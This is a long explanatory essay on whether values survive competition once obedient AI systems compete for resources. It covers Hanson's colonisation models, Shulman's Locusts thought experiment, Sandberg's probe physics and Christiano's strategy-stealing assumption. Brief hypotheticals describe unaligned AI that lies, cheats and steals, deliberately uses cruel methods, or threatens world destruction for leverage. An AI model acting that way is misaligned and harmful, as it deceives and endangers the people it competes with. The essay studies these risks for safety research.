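# Values that can wait and values tied to existing people and places: what competition costs each

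## Two kinds of values and the cost of competing

Writers on the long-term future have argued for years about whether good values can survive open competition for resources. AI changes this argument because AI systems may come to do most of the competing for people, possibly without changing what those people want. How much people then lose by competing depends partly on what they value.

Suppose two people each have an AI system that obeys perfectly. One wants as many happy lives as possible, no matter when or where they exist or what they are made of. The other wants the people she knows now, and the forest behind her house, to flourish. The two AI systems are equally capable and start with the same money and machines. The first AI can spend a thousand years only growing richer, with almost no loss to its goal. If the second AI does the same, the people she knows will be dead by the end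 and the forest may well have been cleared for a quarry.

AI safety researchers call each of these people a principal, meaning the person or group whose wishes an AI system carries out.

### The dream-time argument

The worry that competition strips values away is older than today's AI. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people in rich societies live in a brief and unusual period. They have far more than they need to survive, so they can act on false beliefs, or on values that don't help them survive or reproduce, and still live long and comfortably.

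Hanson thinks the buffer will disappear. Wealth per person has risen because income has grown faster than population, but income cannot keep growing that fast. Even if it doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, and the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. (Growth would pass a factor of 10^70 after some 23,000 years.) Population can catch up in the meantime. Birth rates have fallen in rich countries, but groups such as the Hutterites and the Mormons grow much faster than their neighbours, and if their descendants keep having many children, they will eventually outgrow the economy. Income per person then falls back to near subsistence, unless some strong central power prevents it. People that poor cannot sustain values that use up resources and bring none in. Those who hold such values leave fewer descendants, and behaviour drifts back towards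 whatever aids survival and growth. Hanson nevertheless expects the inhabitants of this world to be "basically happy".

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives a second reason to think the present is misleading. Technology now changes so quickly that a practice well suited to one period has no time to displace its rivals before the next begins. If technological change slows, well-suited practices will have that time. Assadi's historical example is farming, which yielded more food per acre than foraging. Farming societies therefore had more people when the two fought over land, and they won, even though early farmers were worse fed and sicker than foragers. Nobody was in a position to choose that outcome, and probably few people would have chosen it.

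The argument has weaknesses. A reader commenting on *This is the Dream Time* objected that free reproduction is an odd thing to take for granted, since whoever is in charge will restrict it where it causes trouble. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) want such restrictions for digital minds, because software can copy itself so fast that a fall to subsistence could be abrupt. One rule they suggest would require anyone creating a new mind to first set aside enough money to support it. That takes coordination, which may or may not exist. Millidge argues in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that human values themselves came out of competition near subsistence. This is some reason to doubt that competition erases everything people care about, though it gives little assurance about minds that reproduce by copying. In *Dreamtime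 drift* (2024), Hanson kept the broad picture but thought he had missed how fast culture changes from within and how painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be.

### Growing now and spending later

All of this assumes that a party whose values divert resources from competing acts on them while the competition is still running. An AI system that keeps its goals can instead put everything into growth now, as a rival with no other aim would. It can use its resources for what its principal cares about later, once further growth no longer brings a benefit.

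Nearly any goal about the far future gives a reason to survive and gather resources first. Paul Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013) illustrates this with two competitors, one hoping to fill the universe with happy people and the other with copies of itself. The first would be foolish to start by making people happy while the second spread unchecked.

Christiano gives two explanations for why history has not looked like this. First, animals, including humans, mostly do not reason backwards from distant goals, so the ones that multiplied had a direct drive to do so. Second, humans copy their values badly. Children grow up with values of their own, and a foundation meant to last for generations has to hire new staff, who slowly pull it back towards whatever the pool of available employees believes. Money saved for three centuries to support a particular cause would in practice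 end up under the control of people with different values.

A value-stable AI system, meaning one that keeps pursuing its original goals through copying and over long periods, removes the second obstacle. Assadi gives reasons to think such systems are possible: software can use error correction to preserve complicated information exactly, it does not age, so it needs no successors who might disagree with it, and if its goals do change, someone may be able to reset it to an earlier state.

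It is less clear whether a value-stable system can also compete. One reader told Christiano that the value-stable systems people manage to build in time might be too inefficient to survive against other designs. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) mentions a related disadvantage, which is that a party that does not care what its successors value can avoid using the resources others devote to preventing drift. Nobody has measured the size of this disadvantage. The opening comparison assumes that both owners have stable values, so any such disadvantage affects them equally.

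If values do hold steady, Christiano thinks selection will favour patience rather than selfishness. Patient investors earn higher returns and end up with much of the wealth, and he expects patience to increase political influence and family size too. He also concludes that preferences about what happens to oneself will eventually lose nearly all their weight. So the reply to Hanson works very well for the owner who wants happy lives, but much less well for the owner who cares about her particular neighbours and forest.

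### What the expansion tax measures

The expansion tax is the growth, speed or final share of resources that a party loses, compared with a rival that cares only about expanding, because of what it values. For final shares a simple formula will do:

tax = 1 − (the party's final share ÷ the share a pure expander would have reached from the same start)

If a pure expander would have ended with 40 per cent of everything and the party ends with 30 per cent, the tax is a quarter.

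This differs from the cost that usually worries AI researchers. Carlsmith separates three things that often come together in one person: the labour, the values that direct the labour, and the thing valued. When a parent hires a security guard to protect the children, the guard supplies the labour, the parent supplies the values, and the children are the thing valued. If AI systems supply the labour, the slowness of human workers no longer matters. Making an AI pursue the intended goal may still be hard, and the extra cost of doing so is what "alignment tax" usually means. But even if researchers solved that problem completely, the children would still need guarding, and a rival without children could spend the guard's wages on something else. Carlsmith has doubts about whether values and labour can be separated this cleanly, but the distinction helps identify the costs that would remain even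 if AIs were perfectly obedient.

The measure does not count waste that falls on everyone equally. If two parties each burn a tenth of their fuel racing to the same star, both are poorer, but neither has fallen behind the other. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this kind of waste because both parties would be glad to agree on a slower race. A rival that gains an advantage from someone else's attachments has no such reason to agree.

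The size of the tax also depends on the choice of rival. Carlsmith concedes that it is "a little cheat-sy" to pick, from all possible value systems, the one that does best against good values. A rival with frail people of its own to protect would face much the same tax. The pure expander is a benchmark, and real competitors may be much less competitive.

### Three questions about a value

People tend to confuse three questions about a value: whether it can wait, whether anything else can serve in its place, and whether it has an upper limit. They confuse them because the standard examples of patient goals, such as happy lives or the paperclips in AI thought experiments, can wait, can be achieved with any matter, and have no upper limit.

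A deferrable value loses little or nothing if its satisfaction comes much later. A fungible value is one that any sufficient stock of general resources can satisfy, whatever and wherever they are. The two properties come apart:

| | Any resources will serve (fungible) | Only one particular thing will serve (not fungible) |
|---|---|---|
| **Can wait** | Happy lives, created anywhere in the next billion years | A monument, to be built one day on one particular hill |
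| **Cannot wait** | A comfortable life for oneself, from any goods | The survival of one's living mother |

The monument builder can postpone all the masonry, but she cannot let a rival level the hill, because no later fortune could restore it. She has to hold the hill, or trust others to leave it alone, for as long as the competition lasts. The person who wants a comfortable life, by contrast, does not care which house or which food he has and can move whenever a place becomes dangerous, but he has to keep spending resources that could otherwise compound. His entry in the table is based on the assumption that he survives. The wish to stay alive belongs with the mother's entry, because it is an attachment to one irreplaceable person. Such an attachment brings both burdens, since the mother needs food and medicine this year as well as protection from anyone who might threaten her.

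The values in the right-hand column are present-bound, meaning that the object of each is a particular existing person, ecosystem, place, culture or thing that no later substitute fully replaces. Whether a value is present-bound depends on its object, not on when the money must be spent, which is why the monument qualifies.

Technology can turn a value that is tied to existing people into one that can wait. Bostrom and colleagues point out that life extension, or suspended animation with minds in digital storage, would make more people patient, since they could expect to be around to enjoy what they had saved. A person who could safely sleep through the competition could defer even his own comfort. Ignorance can have the opposite effect. A principal who wants to create happy lives can leave this until later only if the AI already has a good enough account of what counts as a happy life. Otherwise,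 the principal has to survive to work that out. The forum comment *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* similarly distinguishes values that need continuously living humans to say what the resources are for from values that do not.

A limited amount of resources can almost completely satisfy a satiable value, while a scalable value always gains from more. Happy lives are a scalable value, at least for someone who thinks twice as many are twice as good. For most people, a comfortable life and a mother's survival are satiable values.

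Bostrom and colleagues show that a rich enough world could meet satiable values with a small share of its output. Giving each of 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year would cost about $304 trillion, nearly four times world output in 2017, which was about $81 trillion at market prices. If output grew by a factor of about 75, the same scheme would take 5 per cent of it. At that point, they argue, how generous the powerful are matters less than whether they are generous at all. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity".

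The same figures also show that a satiable need can still be unaffordable if it cannot wait. The income scheme costs 5 per cent for someone who can wait until the economy is 75 times larger, but it is out of reach for someone who needs it now. A party with an urgent need must spend on it while still poor, when each unit spent would otherwise have multiplied. Some urgent needs are inexpensive even then, and a rich owner can easily buy her mother's medicine. The cost of protecting someone is harder to bound, because it depends on how much an attacker is willing to spend as well as on the person's own modest needs. Carlsmith lists the need to protect frail biological humans as a vulnerability that rivals may lack.

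Satiability also matters because losing resources does not always mean losing a proportionate amount of what one values. If a party wants as many happy lives as possible, losing a quarter of its resources means losing about a quarter of what it wanted. A party that wants only its mother to be safe and a forest to remain standing may lose the same share of resources without losing anything it cares about, provided it keeps enough to protect them.

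### The claim to be tested

Most people hold values in several cells at once. A woman may give money to help strangers, want a decent house, nurse her father, and hope to restore the chapel in her village some day. Christiano thinks most of what people want today concerns what happens to them in the near term. An AI acting faithfully for her could postpone some of these goals but would have to spend resources on the rest along the way, so her tax would depend on how much of each she wanted.

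The claim is that only values which are both deferrable and fungible lose little to the expansion tax. It could be wrong in either direction. If holding a hill or keeping a mother safe takes a negligible part of a party's resources, present-bound values lose little too. And values that can wait may lose more than they appear to. Carlsmith imagines a rival that burns whole galaxies for a one per cent gain in the speed of reaching the next one. A party that wants to turn those galaxies into happy lives can match that speed only by burning them too.

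## How growing first and spending later keeps the cost small

A race to settle space is the hardest test of a plan to wait, because it could last billions of years, it might be impossible to police, and a party that fell behind might never catch up. It is also the case people have done the most calculations on.

### A frontier that spends everything on speed

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models colonisation as a repeating cycle. A "seed", a craft that can build a whole industry from raw materials, lands at an "oasis" such as a star and grows a colony. The colony later turns what it has accumulated into new seeds and launches them at oases further out. Dust, radiation and breakdowns destroy many of them on the way. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first.

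The number of new colonies that one colony can expect to found, when there are still plenty of empty oases, is

G = R ÷ (C × A)

where R is the resources it has at launch (after paying for the launch facility), C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. A colony with a million units of resources, seeds costing ten units each and a survival rate of one in a thousand would found 100 new colonies.

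Colonists this prolific cannot stay at the front for long. Eventually some will launch slightly earlier, with fewer seeds, or fly slightly faster and accept heavier losses. They found fewer colonies, but still more than one each, so their line keeps growing while it moves ahead of the others. Then a hastier line overtakes them. This stops only when G, the average number of colonies each colony founds, has fallen to one, because any further haste would make the line die out. At that point all the growth at the oases goes into moving the frontier faster. Hanson concludes that at a stable frontier, on average, only one of all the seeds launched from an oasis survives to settle another.

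If seeds face a constant risk per light year, halving that risk reduces A to its square root. A trillion ordinary seeds are then worth a million seeds that face half the risk, so a frontier colony would pay up to a million times as much for each safer seed.

Colonists who fall behind the frontier still have the preferences that the race selected for, so they hurry to catch up instead of settling down to build anything lasting. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The front-runners ignore resources that cannot support fast growth. A slower wave might use them later, though a wave moving at 79 per cent of the first one's speed would cover only about half the volume.

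The model needs colonists with varied values, colonies free to act on those values, and enough time for selection to work. It also assumes that people who no longer have a realistic chance of regaining the front keep behaving as if they were still in the race, though a party with a purpose beyond the race has no reason to do that.

### The Locusts and the Eudaimonians

In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. One, the Locusts, cares only about expanding as fast as possible, while the other, the Eudaimonians, wants to turn star systems into large numbers of rich, happy lives. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible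 galaxies and only then start creating lives.

During the race, the only extra thing they need to carry is a set of instructions for what to do afterwards. Any probe that can build an industry at a strange star already needs an AI system, star maps and a huge technical library, which Shulman guesses might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The instructions add very little to that.

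| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Extra data for the later purpose | 1 part in a billion | Assumed |
| Loss of speed | 1 part in a trillion | Assumed, because the rest of the probe may outweigh its data storage by orders of magnitude |
| Distance travelled | 10 billion light years | Round figure for the scale of the race |
| Distance behind at the end | 0.01 light years | Follows from the two rows above |

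Both small fractions are guesses about machines that nobody has designed. The lag grows in proportion to the loss of speed, so if Shulman's second guess is a thousand times too low, the Eudaimonians end up 10 light years behind. The argument also rests on the assumptions that nothing travels faster than light and that copying errors don't corrupt the instructions.

The owners could put off deciding as well as spending. Instead of describing a happy life in the probes' instructions, they could program the probes to obey orders sent later.

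A lag of 0.01 light years means arriving about four days late. The share of territory lost as a result can be far more than a trillionth, depending on how much chance affects arrival times. If both sides launched from the same place and every flight went to plan, the Eudaimonians would reach every galaxy four days late and get none of them. Shulman replies that chance would swamp the difference, since stars are unevenly spaced and probes hit things. Suppose luck makes the gap between two rival probes' arrivals vary with a standard deviation of ten years. The Eudaimonians' chance of winning each galaxy then falls from 50 per cent to about 49.96 per cent, an expansion tax of 0.08 per cent. They could cancel even that by launching four days earlier.

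The expansion of the universe limits how much a slower civilisation can lose to a faster one, because it carries distant galaxies out of reach. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) puts the limit of reach at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light years. In a static, endless universe, any handicap would eventually be decisive. If the two civilisations started 10 light years apart, the slower one would end up with a ball of space about 10 trillion light years across, and the faster one would get everything outside it. But that ball is hundreds of times wider than the region either side could ever reach in the real universe.

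### When the burning stops

Carrying instructions takes few resources, but the Eudaimonians also have to match whatever the Locusts do to go faster. In Shulman's deliberately absurd examples, Locusts behind the frontier might take solar systems apart to build rockets with a 1 in 10 trillion chance of catching up with the front, or dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes and send the leaders advice that speeds them up by a trillionth.

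The Eudaimonians would do some of this too, because burning one star system leaves more room for happy lives in the end if it can be expected to win two more. They should keep burning as long as each unit burned wins more than one unit of usable resources, while the Locusts keep burning as long as it wins anything at all. The two strategies differ only over burns that win something but less than they use up.

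Burning resources to expand faster becomes less worthwhile as the universe fills up. Early on, a slightly faster probe may be the ancestor of colonies in thousands of galaxies. Later, few empty places are left, and the last systems to be settled have nothing beyond them worth racing for. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn these last systems and could cut back well before reaching them. The systems settled late hold a great deal of matter, because about half of a sphere's volume lies in the outermost fifth of its radius.

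The switch from growth to use also happens place by place. In a comment under Shulman's post, Hanson agreed with the central claim. A party that controls a large part of the early frontier can keep a large part of the unburned resources if it first competes as hard as everyone else and uses an oasis only after that oasis is too far behind the front to affect it. He added that this requires "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

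Hanson also pointed to his earlier discussion of colonists who stay behind. In the published version, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, he argues that a lineage can remain competitive at the front for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of resources at oases far behind it. Selection works against this only weakly, but the diverted resources determine who fills the region later, because a few remaining settlers can develop their oasis, repel newcomers and then spread to the abandoned oases nearby.

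The Locusts' single-mindedness can become a weakness. Suppose each side holds half the frontier, and the Eudaimonians leave settlers at one oasis in a thousand while the Locusts leave none. The Eudaimonians could eventually occupy the abandoned oases on both sides, although the Locusts would already have used up the best of what was there. Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants a million years from now.

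### How much speed burning can buy

Carlsmith's Locusts, rivals that burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, look like a serious problem for this argument. Over 10 billion light years, 1 per cent is a lead of 100 million light years, which is far too large for chance to mask. Early in the race, the Eudaimonians would gladly burn a galaxy for that lead. Late in the race, they would refuse because the lead could no longer win them a galaxy's worth of territory, and the Locusts would then gain on them. Carlsmith adds that the Eudaimonians cannot solve this by negotiating, because the Locusts want to burn galaxies.

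Physics limits how often anyone will face this choice. Sandberg, who wrote his report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers a group that makes a fraction f of its resources into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. The probes' speed, as a fraction of the speed of light, is

v = √(1 − f²)

Spending half the resources on energy gets the probes to 87 per cent of light speed. Spending nine tenths gets them to 99.5 per cent, and spending ninety-nine hundredths gets them to 99.995 per cent. That last step reduces the mass of the probes tenfold and makes them half a per cent faster. No rival can go more than about 1 per cent faster than a probe moving at 99 per cent of light speed, however many resources it burns.

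Expansion would also use only a small share of the resources it could reach. By Sandberg's figures, the mass-energy of one solar system could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes, at 96 per cent of light speed, to each of the 10^22 stars within reach. For a fixed probe mass, the resources needed rise roughly in proportion to the energy per probe. Even at the highest speed he considers, where radiation from the Big Bang becomes an obstacle, launching the probes would take at most about 100 million solar systems, or one in every 10^14 of the reachable stars.

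Braking could change these numbers a lot. A probe that travels at 99.5 per cent of light speed and slows down with an ideal rocket must weigh about 20 times as much as its payload at launch. With a fusion rocket, the factor is about 80 billion. Sending a 30-gram payload to every reachable star would then take about 125 suns. That is still a negligible part of the total, but a heavy payload with a poor engine would use more. Dust and radiation probably also set a practical speed limit, and once both sides reach it, more fuel doesn't help either of them.

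By the same arithmetic, a group can reach a target sooner by gathering resources first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources goes directly to a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group would take 361 years if it went directly, but it can arrive in 214 if it first settles nearby systems and gathers their resources before setting out for the target. To win, it must gather for at least 7 years but no more than 40, after which the other group's head start is too great. The richer group could have done the same, and Sandberg calls its failure to do so a major strategic mistake.

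Not everyone accepts that the loss is small. The forum post *[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization* describes probes that gather matter and copy themselves in flight, so that they can settle a whole galaxy at once on arrival. To use the matter they pass, they must accelerate some of it to their own speed and throw the rest backwards, and the faster they fly, the more they waste. The post's author expects an uncoordinated race to burn a large proportion, perhaps most, of all reachable resources as rocket fuel.

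Commenters objected that collecting matter slows a probe down, and that going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed takes enormous extra energy for very little gain. The energy per kilogram rises about three and a half times. The author replied that probes could stop rarely enough to average more than 90 per cent of light speed. Much of this dispute is about how many stops the fastest route includes. This matters because probes that fly directly from home burn resources only in the home system, while probes that hop can burn more at every stop and give Hanson's selection many generations in which to work. Sandberg finds that stopping to accelerate again greatly extends the range of probes travelling at half the speed of light, but does little for those already close to it. The post doesn't estimate how much would burn, so Sandberg's calculation seems the better guide for now.

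He allows an exception when both sides are at the speed limit. They can still launch more probes in the hope that one gets lucky, and this kind of competition can absorb any amount of resources.

A participant in a forum debate about strategy-stealing offered a toy model of such a contest. Two players each own half of one galaxy and burn part of their holdings to compete for a second galaxy of the same size, which is divided in proportion to how much each burned. If both want to keep as much as possible, each burns half of its holdings. Each ends up with three quarters of a galaxy, but could have had a whole one if they had agreed not to burn anything and to split the second galaxy evenly.

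If one player is a Locust that burns everything, the other player's best response is to burn about 41 per cent of its holdings, which wins it only 29 per cent of the second galaxy. Including what it kept at home, it ends up with 45 per cent of all the surviving resources. A pure expander in its place would have had 50 per cent, so the tax is about 9 per cent.

If the second prize is at least twice the size of the first galaxy, the best response to a Locust is to burn everything too, in which case the two sides split the prize equally and the tax is zero. If the prize is half the size of the first galaxy or smaller, it isn't worth competing for. So a party that is saving for later loses ground to a Locust only towards the end of the race, when the remaining prizes are small compared with what it already holds. These thresholds assume that each side wins territory in strict proportion to what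 it burns.

### Keeping what has been won

A party that stops racing and starts building also has to keep its territory. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence beats attack in space at about 80 per cent. Distances are vast and an attack takes a lot of resources to send, so whoever arrives first can protect a system with a small fraction of its resources. The commenter concluded that doing nothing about Locusts would lose perhaps 20 per cent of the future's value. That figure is an average over possible worlds, assuming almost nothing is lost if defence wins and almost everything is lost if it doesn't.

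Some physical reasoning supports the 80 per cent. In a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin explains Millidge's analysis of a war between neighbouring galaxies. A laser fired across 2.5 million light years is aimed at where its target was millions of years ago, so anything that moves unpredictably is very hard to hit. A missile can correct its course, but one travelling at 90 per cent of light speed gives up to 250,000 years' warning, and the defender only needs to nudge it aside. An invasion fleet must brake in full view of its enemy. Wiblin concludes that even a civilisation that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by staying at home.

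That conclusion depends on the defender spreading out and moving. The most efficient structures, such as collectors built around a star, follow predictable paths and are easy targets. A builder may therefore have to accept a less efficient design, while a Locust that has burned its fuel and left has nothing there to protect. The commenter also thought it about 40 per cent likely that some agent could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would spread and destroy everything in its path. The 80 per cent figure excludes this possibility because nobody would gain territory from it.

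Sandberg assumes that nobody can take claimed resources, since an owner facing defeat could destroy them and leave the invader with a loss. Shulman accepts that the need for defence might spoil very slow plans, such as drawing out a star's energy over trillions of years. In that case, he suggests, the owners could use the resources up quickly.

### What a value needs in order to wait

The argument works for the Eudaimonians because of what they value, but it may not work for other goals. A goal can wait only if it has no deadline before the switch from growth to spending. The length of the wait depends on the kind of race. *[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization* cites earlier estimates that launching a probe at every reachable galaxy from one solar system would take between six hours and eleven thousand years, after which the home system would be free for other uses. If the race proceeds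 by hops, a system must wait until the front has moved too far away for its help to matter. In both cases the wait begins only once the necessary industry exists, so the plan does not help someone who wants to end a famine this year.

The value must also not shrink with delay. If a principal cares 0.1 per cent less about a happy life for each year it is postponed, then a life postponed by ten thousand years has about 1/22,000 of its original weight. That principal would start spending long before the race was over. For some goals waiting helps, because the same energy allows far more computation in a colder universe. Sandberg warns that using resources too early could lose a factor of 10^30.

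Finally, the value must not depend on anything that has to survive the contest. In the toy contest with a large second prize, the Eudaimonians' best move was to burn everything they owned in the first galaxy. They lose nothing they care about, because happy lives in the second galaxy are just as good. For someone competing for the sake of their mother, who lives in the first galaxy, the same move would win the contest but kill her.

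## Why general-purpose resources can serve almost any goal

The Eudaimonians can burn one galaxy to win another because happy lives need matter and energy, but no particular matter or energy. Much of what people and companies compete for on Earth, such as money, electricity, computer chips and land, is also useful for almost any purpose, so they can gather it before deciding how to use it.

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, uses this to argue that people with their own AI need not lose ground to unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that nobody wanted it to have. He imagines that humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls the other 1 per cent. Humans might then hope that at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources will eventually go to things they like.

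### The symmetry argument

Suppose the humans split into 99 groups, each with 1 per cent of the resources and each as good as the AI at gaining influence. The AI and the 99 groups then differ only in what they want. None has reason to expect more than the others, so each should end up with about 1 per cent of the total, which leaves the humans with 99 per cent.

The argument rests on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that whatever an unaligned AI could do to shape the long-run future, a human group of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and power whose owner can decide later how to use them. It has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they will want in the long run.

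The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts, so the second player cannot have a guaranteed win. If the second player had a winning plan, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that plan, without spying on the second player. Similarly, Christiano explains in his replies to readers that the humans' AI would find its strategy by whatever method its rival had used, rather than by watching the rival and imitating it.

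Christiano takes the symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher who proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* (2017). In her model, players divide a fixed total under rules that treat them all alike. If a coalition knows its opponents' policy and contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than one, it can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average.

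To do so, the coalition forms k − 1 teams, each the same size as the opposition, and each team independently chooses its moves by the opposition's own policy. Because the rules treat everyone alike, each team expects the same share as the opposition. Call that share s. The k shares cannot add up to more than the whole, so

k × s ≤ 1

and the opposition gets at most 1/k. With 99 human groups and one AI, k is 100 and the AI gets at most 1 per cent.

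The guarantee is weaker against a larger opposition. In one game, five people each choose red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, and the smaller group divides the money. If two players form an alliance and choose different colours, the other three lose at least 50 cents in total, whatever they choose. When the payoffs are rescaled so that the players divide a fixed prize, those three, who are three fifths of the players, get at most half of it, which is exactly the share that Taylor's theorem guarantees them.

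A party with less than half the players has no guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which the prize goes to everyone who picks the most popular option. If a majority secretly agrees on one option out of a thousand, outsiders can only guess, and on average they get no more than a thousandth of the prize. Christiano makes a similar point about real life. People can gain influence by working mainly with others who share their values, a strategy that a majority can copy from a minority but not vice versa. So the theorem is little help to a single owner who wants happy lives and holds a millionth of the world's wealth. She can still copy her rivals' investments, but she also needs a contest in which size brings no great advantage.

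The model also assumes a fixed total, but in real contests someone can destroy part of it. In one of Christiano's examples, a group with 1 per cent of the influence threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the other 99 per cent can't make an equivalent threat. He has no firm view on how serious this problem is.

The best strategy also depends on a party's circumstances. A company that owns a river can build a dam, but a rival in the desert can't do the same. Taylor suggests that the rival should copy a method for turning its own circumstances into a plan for gathering resources. In the desert, that plan might be to install solar panels. She adds that it is not obvious how to extract such a method from another party's behaviour.

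### Copying every step but the last

Carlsmith's standard example is a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competing with a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. The two do the same things throughout the competition and differ only at the end, when one builds happy minds and the other builds paperclips.

Money is the easiest resource to gather in this way. Christiano writes that an AI working for people can copy an unaligned AI's strategy exactly, except that the money goes into a different bank account. People already do something similar when they buy an index fund, which holds a small piece of many companies. They get the market's return without knowing how the companies earn it.

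*Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), a list of open questions about how people might slowly lose influence to AI, includes this comparison among the most prominent objections to that worry. But it expresses doubt that property rights will hold by default. If they fail, a bank balance will buy nothing, and people will have copied the wrong strategy.

Energy and computing power depend less on other people's promises. A solar farm produces the same current whether its owner plans to run a paperclip factory or a hospital. A data centre can spend ten years designing better batteries and then run happy digital minds, and the battery designs would be worth just as much to an owner who wants paperclips. Some equipment, such as a machine for bending wire into paperclips, does only one job. But even a paperclip maximiser, if it were patient, would not buy such machines early,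 because they would earn it nothing during the competition.

Two parties cannot both occupy the same valley, so a party that wants to match a rival's seizure of territory must take a similar valley somewhere else. This works if there are enough valleys with about the same sunlight and ore. If there is only one good site, someone will miss out, but a utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser of equal strength have equal chances of getting it. The loser can try to make up for the loss elsewhere, since neither wanted that site for its own sake.

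How efficiently a party uses its resources at the end makes no difference to the expansion tax. What a party finally gets is

amount of what it wants = its share × total resources × yield

where the yield is how much of the thing it wants one unit of resources can produce. Suppose one happy life takes as much matter and energy as a billion paperclips. The utilitarian then ends up with a billion times fewer lives than its rival has paperclips, but each still has half of everything, so the tax is zero. Christiano thinks that human decisions now affect the long run mostly through the shares, or by causing extinction. Their effect on the total is small because they speed up or delay the settlement of space by decades, while astronomical events take millions of millennia.

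Some kinds of influence cannot be transferred like this. Christiano imagines a parliament with obscure rules, where some manoeuvre helps one set of values but is useless to anyone with different ones. For strategy-stealing to work, the people disadvantaged would need to be able to set up another parliament, and he is unsure whether it would work even then.

### What the resources must be able to produce

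Carlsmith uses the example of the parent who hires a security guard to distinguish the labour, the values directing it and the things valued. He applies the same division to a common picture of life after advanced AI, in which everyone has an AI assistant that makes money, fights wars and protects its owner. The assistant then brings back resources, and the owner does something nice with them.

In this picture, AI supplies the labour and is instructed to serve its owner's values. No rival can have better workers, because anyone can use the same kind of AI. But this also assumes that what the owner values will not exist until the AI returns. That is true for the utilitarian, because the people who will live those happy lives have not been born, so nobody can harm them during the competition. The parent's children are already alive, so the parent cannot safely copy a childless rival who spends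 nothing on guards.

Strategy-stealing therefore shows only that two parties can end up with similar stocks of resources. That gets a party what it wants only if the resources can later produce it. A party that wants many happy lives can create them later with enough energy and matter, but the parent can't use any amount of resources to bring their children back once they are dead.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI safety, described a related problem in a comment under Christiano's post. An unaligned AI might use up resources valuable for human goals to get resources valuable for its own. If the humans' AI copies it, people may work out what they wanted only after the resources they need for it are gone. Dai then withdrew the point, because Christiano meant the policy to last only for an interim period, perhaps a thousand years, and to end before anyone had touched most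 of the universe's resources. This is a good answer for someone who wants to use distant stars, but a poor one for someone who cares about a forest on Earth, where the competition starts.

Christiano notes a difficulty particular to humans. They often give the AI its instructions and are also what those instructions are meant to protect, so a rival has reason to threaten or manipulate them.

### Costs that remain when any resources will do

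A goal can be both deferrable and fungible and still lose a lot to competition. Christiano thinks strategy-stealing is most likely to fail because people cannot make AI pursue their goals. A perfectly obedient AI removes that problem, but strategy-stealing can also fail for several other reasons unrelated to attachment to particular people or places.

Some parties refuse to use certain means to get resources. A paperclip maximiser that will lie, cheat and steal may gain more than a utilitarian that will not. Christiano concedes that strong scruples probably break the assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He expects people's short-term preferences to be mostly compatible with defence and gathering resources, but says he isn't confident.

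A party with no absolute rules may still dislike the methods the best strategy requires. In *Consciousness and competition*, a Forethought podcast interview, Carlsmith gives the example of a political regime that is highly efficient because it exploits its workers. Dai's example is an AI whose fastest methods involve large numbers of suffering computer programs. Dai adds that an unaligned AI might choose such methods deliberately, so that kinder competitors could not follow. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure whether this was possible.

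The size of the loss depends on how bad the suffering is compared with the resources gained by causing it. Suppose a utilitarian and an equal rival can each end up with 100 units of resources by decent methods or 120 by cruel ones, and the rival chooses cruelty. If the utilitarian considers the suffering as bad as losing 30 units, it does better to refuse. It then has 100 of the 220 units, or about 45 per cent instead of half, which is an expansion tax of about 9 per cent. If it considers the suffering only as bad as losing 5 units, it does better to copy the rival. The expansion tax is then zero because the utilitarian keeps its half share, but the tax leaves out the suffering, which is still a loss by the utilitarian's standards.

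Recklessness can be an advantage too. Suppose a party with 1 per cent of all resources can double its share, at everyone else's expense, by taking a 10 per cent risk of destroying the world. If it cares only about what it owns, it should accept, since a 90 per cent chance of holding 2 per cent is better than a certain 1 per cent. But if it values others' resources even 8 per cent as much as its own, it should refuse, because the gamble also puts the other 99 per cent at risk. A utilitarian whose neighbours live fairly happy lives would therefore refuse, while a paperclip maximiser whose neighbours make few paperclips would accept.

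Christiano does not think recklessness matters much, because causing extinction on purpose seems far easier than causing it by accident. Dai pointed out that some people want everyone dead, for example to end all suffering, and could build AI systems with that aim. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

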